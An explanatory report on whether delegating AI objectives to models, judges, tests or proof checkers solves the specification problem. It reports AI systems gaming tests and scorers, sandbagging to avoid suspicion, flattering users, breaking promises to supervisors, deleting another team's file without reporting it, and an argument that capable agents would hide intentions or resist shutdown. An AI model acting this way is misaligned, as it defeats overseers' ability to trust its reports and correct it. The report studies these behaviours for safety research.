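In mathematics, a proof checker can serve the same purpose as the rules of Go. Someone writes a statement in a formal language such as Lean, and a model writes a proof in the same language. The checker tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and the result is the reward. Unlike DeepSeek's trained verifier, the checker accepts a flawed proof only if its own code has a bug.

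However, the checker tests a proof only against the statement it receives. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. If the person who formalises it omits the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and a model could earn full reward for refuting a misstated version of a true theorem. Contradictory assumptions cause the opposite problem. If a statement begins "let *p* be an even prime greater than 2", the checker will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such *p* exists (own examples).

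In both cases the proof is valid, but the statement is not the one people had in mind. Replacing the objective "a proof that convinces the judge" with "a proof of this formal statement" is much safer, but the new objective is still a proxy. People also have to decide which statements are worth proving.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean. Readers who trust Lean's checker don't need to follow these proofs line by line, but they need to confirm that the formal statement, including every definition it uses, matches the claim in the manuscript. Mathematicians need to read the manuscripts without formal proofs in full before treating their results as proved, and OpenAI says that results it has not formalised could contain errors.

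A Lean proof attached to a manuscript is good evidence that the result is correct. It is weaker evidence about which objective the model was trained on, because a developer could train a model on other rewards and translate its proofs into Lean afterwards.

### Test suites for code

Software developers usually check a program by running tests, which cover only some of the ways people might use it. Developers of language models reward their models for passing such tests. NIST, the US government's standards agency, notes that these developers increasingly use reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development, and have begun to encounter reward hacking on such tasks.

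A test can accept a bad program or reject a good one. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 problems from real software projects, which professional developers screened to remove unfair ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

The auditors examined only problems that were difficult for models, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up about one in six of the 500 (own arithmetic). OpenAI also found that frontier models had been exposed to some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

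A flawed test does more damage as a reward than as a measurement. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts dates, and the test checks for a function called `sort_dates`, a name the task doesn't give. A correct program that uses another name gets a reward of 0, while a program that tampers with the test so that it always passes gets 1 (own example). Training then favours the second program, even though the test's author knew what a good solution looked like.

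A sound test can also reward a correct answer reached in the wrong way. The makers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. The model had found roughly a quarter of its correct answers by looking through the projects' version history and copying the official fixes. The copied fixes passed the tests because they were correct.

A language model can represent the intended objective fairly well and still act on a different one. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports that models from several developers obtained impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code or subverting the setup of the task. When asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users would not want it. A model's knowledge of human preferences is therefore of limited use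 to designers unless training also makes the model act on it.

Spelling out the intention in the prompt does not reliably help either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives METR's rates of reward hacking on one task under different instructions. The rate was 80 percent with the original prompt, 80 percent with a request not to cheat, 70 percent with a request not to reward hack, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The round figures suggest that METR ran each version only a few times, so these differences may be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

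Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the length of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

A model's measured success rate depends on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 70 percent if cheating counts as success and 50 percent if it counts as failure. If evaluators exclude the 20 tasks where it cheated, the rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5 percent (own example). None of these rates is clearly right, because the model might have been able to solve some of the 20 tasks honestly.

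### Approval as a reward

Automated tests can't score most conversations, so developers rely on learned rewards and often combine several. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping the flattery in check. Changing only the weight of such an added reward can change which behaviour the training favours. In an invented example, a candid answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.4 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.88 to 0.78. If they have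 a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.05 to 1.00.

Before the release, OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But this user trial was a poor check on the reward, which was also based on what users like. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the update.

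Training one model on another's output can spread such a quirk. MIRI describes an episode that OpenAI explained in April 2026, in which models had learned during training to mention creatures such as goblins. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on their outputs, and the resulting feedback loop left several models fixated on creatures. This quirk was harmless and easy to notice, but a subtler preference could spread the same way unnoticed.

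### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which its researchers gave a model invented documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training. The model's behaviour got worse on all six of the researchers' measures of misalignment at about the point where it began to cheat successfully in more than 2 percent of attempts. It did not get worse in this way in a comparison run that used the same tasks but discouraged cheating.

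The invented documents gave the model a head start, so the study shows that realistic training can have this effect but not how often it does. The finding still makes a faulty test a more serious concern, because the harm may extend beyond the tasks the test covers.

One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may use the shortcuts. This seems to work by reducing the conflict between what the developers ask for and what they reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, caution that the model may still carry unwanted behaviour into new situations. Unlike most answers to the specification problem, inoculation prompting keeps the reward and changes the stated intention to match it.

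### Reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a related tendency called reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model in training or a test in an evaluation.

A model can hack its reward without being reward-seeking, and the reverse is also true. For example, a model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeking model might behave very well because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model acts exactly like one that shares their intentions, so developers cannot tell the two apart by watching them.

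The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the work, sets out the procedure:

1. They write two collections of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. One collection describes graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the Python language, and a developer that prefers ordinary loops. The other collection swaps the two preferences.
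2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each collection.
3. They give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each one uses list comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two rates:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here *f* is the feature, in this case list comprehensions. The first rate comes from the copy that learned that the grader *G* prefers *f* and the developer *D* prefers its opposite, and the second comes from the copy that learned the reverse. If reading so much about list comprehensions simply made the model write more of them, both copies would do so and the effect would largely cancel out. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it tends to follow the developer's.

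It would be simpler to state the preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe an odd claim there, or may recognise it as a test. In one transcript, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

Højmark and colleagues applied the procedure to checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so training had made the model more responsive to graders specifically, not to authorities in general.

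They then tested honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, but it needs that tool to finish its task. The table shows the percentage of the time it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points (own arithmetic). The 87 percent was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents, so it was already behaving much as it did when it believed graders reward finishing the task. An evaluator who saw only the 9 percent result would probably conclude that the model was honest, although its honesty depended on a belief about the grader.

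To validate the measure, the researchers trained three models, one to defer to users, one to graders and one to OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it was trained to defer to. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. The gap was 86 points in the one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in the other model, a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5.

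All the o3 checkpoints come from a single training run, and none had the safety training that developers normally add before a release. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The experiment shows that beliefs about the grader caused the difference in behaviour, because the two copies at each stage differed only in the documents they had read, but it does not identify which part of the reinforcement learning made the later checkpoints more sensitive.

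If later work confirms the finding, it matters for any plan to delegate the objective to a judge model. Developers usually respond to bad behaviour by training against it, but Højmark and colleagues point out that this may only teach a reward-seeking model more about what the judge rewards in that situation. Better judgements would improve the model's behaviour where it expected to be judged, but would not determine what it does elsewhere.

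Other evidence shows frontier models attending to how people score them. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident, recorded by Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). METR later judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked.

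### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan independently measures released models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

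Besides tampering with a scorer, the test covers reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

The table gives the rates for eight of the 20 models. Gray Swan's page lists those for Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and the two GPT models, and the news site Fakti.bg reported the other four.

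| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were among the worst. Pan and colleagues found in simulations that more capable agents often did worse on the true reward. Gray Swan's results show that this pattern need not hold across products, because some of the most capable models on the market cheated least. Their developers may have built better training tasks or trained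 harder against cheating.

A low rate is good news for users, but it may mean either that the model has little tendency to cheat or that it recognised the scenario as a test and behaved accordingly. The late o3 checkpoint broke few promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and a low score alone cannot rule out similar behaviour here. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but does not prevent a model from recognising a test.

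### Causes and missing cases

Comparing rates across products does little to explain why the rates differ, because the products differ in data, size, rewards and safety training all at once. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, observe that people discovered most known cases after the fact, in frontier systems where a controlled study is impractical. They therefore rebuild a set of small, classic test environments in text, so that researchers can study language models under controlled conditions.

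In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or inferring the answer from nearby data. Hacking rates ranged from 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, and Thaman compared it with V3 itself. R1-Zero's high rate fits the view that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, although V3 also had further training beyond the base version. These rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the two tests use different tasks and count different things as cheating.

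Observers also miss every hack that fools them. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects complaints about AI agents from public posts. It lists 3,607 incidents, of which a language model labelled 217, or 6 percent, as reward hacking. The site describes them as "Reports, not verified events". The true number could be lower because some users are mistaken, or much higher because users don't report a faulty program that they believe works. Nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed in total, so the rate of reward hacking cannot be calculated from these reports.

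Much of the other evidence comes from the developers. OpenAI explained its sycophancy episode and audited the benchmark, and Anthropic studied hacking in its own training environments. These accounts contain details no outsider could have obtained, and they are often unflattering, which makes them more credible. But the companies choose what to investigate and publish, and a company that reports many problems may simply have looked harder than its competitors. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full editorial control, although it also does private evaluations for AI laboratories.

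Experiments on finished models can answer some causal questions that observation cannot. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of one another's submissions. When they knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated.

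Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied the same cheat when it was labelled as rejected. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had seen an empty record. In a team, other agents may therefore copy a cheat even after a judge catches it, unless developers hide it from them.

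## Arguments over whether delegation only moves the problem

Every system described so far depended on something people supplied, such as Eureka's fitness function, DeepSeek's marked proofs or the tests for a coding task. Some critics conclude that delegation only moves the specification problem and never solves it. Defenders mostly agree that it moves the problem, but think the new version can be much easier.

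### The regress argument

The critics' argument has four premises:

1. A model reliably produces good objectives only if something favours good ones over bad ones, such as its training data, its prompt or a selection criterion.
2. Whatever does this is itself a standard, and it can be wrong.
3. If another model supplies that standard, the first two premises apply to that model as well.
4. The chain of models has to end somewhere, in a standard that no model supplied.

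They conclude that people still have to specify this last standard, so delegation only moves the problem.

The conclusion goes beyond the premises in two ways. First, the chain could end in a standard that nobody specified. Human values came partly from natural selection, which had no designer. Mathewson thinks agents might acquire useful rewards through a similar process, though it could take a very long time. He also asks where the artificial agents' basic drives would come from, and who would decide whether the resulting behaviour was good. A designer who leaves the standard to chance has little reason to expect to get the intended objective.

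Second, the premises do not show that delegation only moves the problem, because moving a problem can also make it easier. AlphaGo's designers specified what counts as winning a game instead of what counts as a good move, which made their task far easier.

Mathewson wants people to stop writing reward functions. He borrows Alan Turing's phrase "the human brake" for the way people slow down a process that a machine could do faster. But he accepts that people must still evaluate the agent, writing that "the only evaluation you can not get rid of is interaction with humans". These views are compatible because judging a result is a different job from writing a formula for it. He adds that the people who supply the judgements may not be the people the agent affects, which is a reason to ask who they are.

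The critics' argument therefore leaves open how the new specification compares with the old one. The new one may need less information from people, or be easier for them to check or correct later. It also has to withstand strong optimization by the agent.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes one of the most developed cases for delegation. It assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, since most people manage to learn one another's, and that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

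They accept that the second assumption fails for some tasks, since checking a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as finding it. They suggest asking for an explanation as well, because an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. This remedy looks weaker after Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which readers received an argument with every answer and training made the arguments for wrong answers more convincing.

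Some outcomes are too technical, too large or too slow to appear for people to evaluate alone. For these, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling:

1. People train a first agent on a task they can judge unaided, using a reward model that learns from their feedback.
2. This agent helps them judge a harder task, for example by summarising material or checking details. Their assisted judgements train a second reward model, which trains a second agent.
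3. The second agent helps them judge a harder task still, and so on.

Suppose the goal is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take people far too long, but assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge whether an assistant had done it well. Each human judgement then trains an assistant that contributes to many later judgements.

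Leike and colleagues compare this to a hierarchy of logical formulas. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent looks for a behaviour *x* that satisfies a test φ, and a person applies the test:

$$\exists x\; \varphi(x).$$

With an assistant, the test can take the form

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y).$$

Here *x* might be a bridge design and *y* a load that could break it. The agent proposes a design, the assistant looks for the most dangerous load, and the person checks only whether the design survives that load. Each further layer adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all", much as each move in a debate does.

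This responds directly to the regress argument. The chain does end with people, but they make only judgements within their ability. If each layer is sound whenever the layer below it is, the whole hierarchy is sound, as in a proof by induction.

However, the induction depends on two conditions that Leike and colleagues leave open. One is that people divide the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out. If nobody checks whether the novel plagiarises another book, training may favour plagiarism, which is the danger that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the division and another could look for omissions. But the second agent would have to learn from someone which omissions matter, and it might miss the same things as the first.

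The other condition is that errors do not build up from layer to layer. Let *e*ₖ be the share of wrong judgements at layer *k*. Suppose each layer adds new errors at a rate ε and passes on *a* times the errors from the layer below:

$$e_k = a\,e_{k-1} + \varepsilon.$$

If ε is 2 percent and *a* is 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 4 percent, however many layers there are. If *a* is 1.2, the error rate passes 50 percent at the tenth layer (own example). A scheme with reliable layers can therefore fail if each one slightly amplifies the mistakes below it.

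Nobody has measured *a* for a tall hierarchy. DeepSeek's mathematical verifier had one extra layer, the meta-verifier, and experts who marked the resulting prover's proofs confirmed that it was very good. The experiments in which weaker models judged debates between stronger ones gave mixed results. *a* therefore probably depends on the subject and is lower where people agree on what counts as an error.

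Leike and colleagues present their proposal as a research direction and say its success is not guaranteed. They call exploitation of the reward model "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They also set aside the question of whose preferences the agent should serve, and claim their method would work for any answer. The method therefore tries to exceed the designers' performance and judgement, but it does not help designers whose values are mistaken.

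### Rewards from experience

David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, think rewards should not come from human judgement. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. For example, Kahn (2026) recalls in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that the experts commenting on AlphaGo's match were sure Move 37 was a mistake, and notes that human raters might have given it a thumbs-down.

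Silver and Sutton want rewards to be grounded, meaning that they come from measured consequences. A health assistant could use a person's heart rate and sleep, a language tutor could use exam results, and an agent working on climate change could use carbon dioxide levels. People can also provide grounded rewards, for example by saying whether a cake they have eaten was tasty. An expert who rates the recipe is only predicting that consequence.

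Their historical argument is that an agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. People moved beyond such ideas by testing them against the world, and an agent could do the same. This is a good argument about facts, but it doesn't easily apply to values. Factory owners in 1820 could have measured how often children were injured in their mills and how long those children lived. The results might have shocked some owners, but they couldn't have measured how much weight to give an injury against a yard of cloth.

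A single measured signal would not let users steer an agent towards whatever they wanted, so Silver and Sutton sketch a scheme with two levels:

- At the lower level, a neural network observes the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and combines measured signals into a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent learns to maximise this reward.
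- At the upper level, the user says how satisfied they are with the results, and the network adjusts the combination to increase their satisfaction.

Suppose the network starts with a simple fitness reward in which *w* is the weight on walking:

$$r = w \times \frac{\text{steps}}{10{,}000} + \frac{\text{hours of sleep}}{8}.$$

With *w* = 1, a day of 25,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep earns 3.13, and a day of 10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep earns 2, so the agent pushes the user towards the exhausting routine. The user complains, and the network lowers *w* to 0.2. The exhausting day now earns 1.13 and the moderate one 1.20, so the agent recommends the moderate routine instead (own example). The user does not have to write a formula or know the right weight, and one complaint affects every later day.

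Silver and Sutton add in a footnote that one could treat the user's feedback as the agent's overall objective and the measured signals as a means of achieving it. This makes their scheme a version of the reward design problem, with user satisfaction as the selection criterion. If Sorg and colleagues' conjecture is right, the outcome depends less on the separate reward and more on the user's feedback as the agent becomes more capable. A blog post, *Experience Is More Than Reward*, also objects that Silver and Sutton do not explain how the process would work, including which signal should take priority when two conflict.

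Silver and Sutton favor this approach largely because people can correct the reward as they go. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the reward could change long before the agent had used up the world's resources. They compare this to how people revise the targets they set for one another when someone games those targets. They accept that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which do not think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

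Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). The funding shows that investors take the approach seriously, but it is not evidence that the reward scheme would work.

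### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems will learn mainly by reinforcement. But Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that their plan would produce a dangerous agent. His argument runs as follows:

1. An agent can satisfy any reward built from measured signals in ways that nobody wants. It could raise a step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.
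2. Human feedback, once it enters the reward, is another measured signal. The agent could raise it by pressuring, deceiving or altering the person who gives it.
3. Adjusting the reward helps only if some available setting is safe. Byrnes imagines a network that chooses weights for 100 signals. If every combination rewards something dangerous, the designers have built a "100-dimensional snake pit", however cleverly the network moves around in it.
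4. Developers now deal with bad behaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. This works until an agent can plan well enough to expect it. An agent that wanted to keep its current goal would then hide its intentions or make itself hard to switch off.
5. Nothing else in the plan would make the agent care about people. It would learn what people want as a fact about them, in the way that a hunter learns what an animal wants, without sharing the aim.

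He concludes that such an agent would cooperate only while cooperation served its own goals.

The fitness example makes the third step more precise. Suppose the paint shaker registers 100,000 steps while the user sleeps for eight hours. The reward is 10*w* + 1, compared with *w* + 1 for a real walk of 10,000 steps and the same sleep. The shaker earns more reward for every positive value of *w*, and if *w* is zero, the agent has no incentive to encourage walking (own example). The network would need a different kind of signal, such as a camera or the user's own report, and the agent might learn to exploit that too.

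This step applies to some agents more than others. A flawed reward can work well for a learner that never finds the flaw, as the novelty reward did for Singh and colleagues' bird. Byrnes assumes the agent is a strong planner that can act widely in the world, but so do Silver and Sutton, because they hope for superhuman agents that discover strategies people would never think of.

The fourth step is a prediction about systems more capable than those available when Byrnes wrote. Some later evidence fits it. Claude Mythos deliberately submitted a worse answer to avoid suspicion, and the o3 checkpoints behaved more honestly when they believed a grader rewarded honesty. Neither case shows an agent protecting a long-term goal from its developers.

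The fifth step depends on how developers build the agent. Byrnes accepts that today's language models mostly take their behaviour from human writing, so their apparent kindness is some evidence of how they will act. He thinks this reassurance is lost when nearly all of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement. Silver and Sutton allow their agents to use language models for some of their reasoning, which might preserve some of the reassurance, though nobody knows how much would survive long training on other rewards.

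### Replies to the objection

Silver had already discussed the paperclip problem on a podcast, which Byrnes quotes. He said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change what it was optimising. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that an agent could also manipulate distress signals, and asks for the code of a reward function that would capture "human well-being".

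A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that developers might have to solve reward hacking before they could build a very capable agent. Reinforcement learning reached superhuman levels in games such as Go, where the reward left almost nothing to exploit. In other fields, an agent that games its rewards would produce papers that look good but don't hold up, or programs that don't work.

Byrnes answered that developers could avoid the problem for a while without solving it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only after the money has been in the bank for some time. The developer doesn't need to understand how the agent earned it. This could make a company rich, and it would work until the agent could seize the button. But it would not work for AI safety research, because the developer would reward whatever research convinced him. The commenter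 thought people could check such research more easily than produce it.

The exchange comes back to Leike and colleagues' second assumption. Waiting for consequences does make evaluation easier in some fields, which gives Silver and Sutton's approach an advantage over the hurried reading in Wen and colleagues' study. A person who has used a program for a year is harder to fool than one who has tested it for ten minutes. But some consequences arrive too late to help, such as liver damage twenty years after taking a medicine that relieves pain today. Others cannot be undone, and the extreme case would be an agent that took control of its own reward.

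Byrnes also considers shortening the agent's horizon, for example by rewarding improved fitness only over the next hour. The agent would then gain little from elaborate schemes, but it could no longer make the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes points out that another group at DeepMind, working on a technique called MONA, tries to avoid effective strategies that people don't understand, which Silver and Sutton regard as the main benefit.

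Byrnes expects that some reward function would produce an agent that is both highly capable and kind, because human brains seem to run on reinforcement learning and many people are both. But he says nobody knows how the human reward system produces kindness.

### Keeping objectives narrow

Another response is to limit what each objective has to cover. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), argues that developers have been optimising general models for a series of imperfect measures, such as user approval and benchmark scores. He suspects that each round of optimisation distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere. He compares the result to a car with a powerful engine and faulty steering, rather than a supercar that wants to take the wheel. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and applications that each do one narrow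 job. For example, a model trained and used only for legal work should not cause wider trouble when it tries to meet its targets.

In Anthropic's experiment, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved worse in other ways, which supports part of this diagnosis. AlphaGo supports part of the remedy, because it played better than its designers even though the objective in Go is narrow and hard to game.

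But a simple measure can still be easy to game, as the CoastRunners score was, and it may leave out more of what the designers want. A narrow job does not remove this difficulty. Marklund and colleagues' imaginary coding agent had only one job, yet its mistakes could affect everyone who relied on the energy grid. Acemoglu's advice is most useful where the job also limits what the agent can affect.

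Narrow objectives also do not cover tasks such as designing a fair tax system or a wise treaty, because no simple measure captures fairness or wisdom. Delegating the objective is most tempting for these tasks. Acemoglu asks "Which humans? Whose objectives?" and notes that the interests of AI companies' leaders differ from those of American workers or people in developing countries. Better measures for narrow tasks would not settle whose objectives to use.

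### Specifying a procedure instead of a standard

All these proposals take people's present judgements, or their satisfaction, as the final authority. An objective that exceeded its designers' values would need some other standard. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an approach he called coherent extrapolated volition. A very capable AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed.

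In Yudkowsky's basic example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this serves Fred better by giving him box B. Extrapolation applies the same idea to deeper mistakes, including mistakes about what is worth wanting.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this kind of delegation as a case of indirect normativity. Designers specify a procedure for finding a standard of good and bad, and leave the AI to carry it out, instead of writing the standard themselves. Bostrom's main argument for this approach is that people in every earlier age held moral views that later generations found badly wrong, so a standard written today would probably contain serious mistakes too. An AI that could reason better than its designers might find and avoid them.

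This is the strongest form of delegation, and it is attractive because people often accept a procedure before they know its result, as when two sides in a dispute agree to go to court. A factory owner in 1820 who would have rejected a ban on child labour might still have agreed to a system that followed what he would want after learning all the facts and thinking carefully. His instructions would contain nothing about child labour, so by the information argument the answer would have to come from elsewhere, namely from facts about people and how they change their minds.

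The main objection is that the procedure itself depends on designers' choices. They must decide whose wishes to include, what counts as knowing more, and how far a person can be idealised before becoming someone else. The order in which people hear arguments may also affect what they conclude. Even if extrapolation worked perfectly for each person, the designers would still need a way to combine the results. Suppose that after ideal reflection people fall into three groups, which rank three policies as follows (own example).

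| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | A | B | C |
| 35 percent | C | B | A |
| 25 percent | B | C | A |

Policy A is the first choice of the most people. If the policy with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters move to their second choice, C beats A by 60 to 40. In pairwise votes, B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. Three reasonable rules pick three different policies, even though nobody in the example needs to learn or reflect any more.

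Yudkowsky's version avoids some of this by acting only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. But someone has to decide how much agreement is enough. If the system needs two-thirds support to choose one policy over another, it does nothing here, and if it needs 60 percent, it chooses B. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it would have left the children in the mills until enough people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

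Designers could use the procedure to settle these questions too, and Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation itself to follow people's wishes about how to extrapolate. They would still need a first version to start from, and that version could produce results that favor keeping it even if it is not the right one. Consulting only factory owners might well lead to the result that only factory owners should be consulted, and a procedure that also included mill workers might support itself in the same way.

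The designers also could not easily check the result. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the people it came from. They would agree with a wish at a short distance once they heard the explanation, as Fred would about the diamond. If the distance were great, the wish might look plainly wrong to them despite any explanation, and they could not tell a correct extrapolation from a faulty one.

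Sutton questions whether people's wishes should always prevail. In 2023, he argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* On this view, an agent that departs from human values has not necessarily failed. But people would still need a way to tell an agent with better values from one with worse values before deciding whether to let an agent act on its values.

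### Where the specification now sits

The table compares the main forms of delegation with writing the whole objective by hand. The assessments are this report's own, based on the theorems, experiments and arguments above.

| Form of delegation | Where the specification now sits | Does it need less information from people? | Can people check it? | Can people correct it later? | Does it withstand optimisation? |
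|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes reward code | The task description and the human fitness function | Usually, if results are easy to score | Yes, by watching the trained agent | Yes, easily in simulation | Only as well as the fitness function does |
| A reward model learns from comparisons | The labellers' choices and instructions | Yes, if people know a good result when they see it | Only where labellers judge well | Yes, with fresh labels | Poorly if the reward model stays fixed |
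| A judge model applies principles or a rubric | The written text and the judge's training | Yes, because the judge adds what it learned from human writing | The text is easy to check, but its application is not | Yes, by editing the text or replacing the judge | Better with a strong judge, but omissions remain |
| A model rewards itself | The starting examples and what the model already knows | Yes | Only with answers from outside | Only with answers from outside | Poorly where the model is confidently wrong |
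| A proof checker tests formal proofs | The formal statement and its definitions | Yes | Yes, by experts who read the statement | Yes | Very well, apart from bugs |
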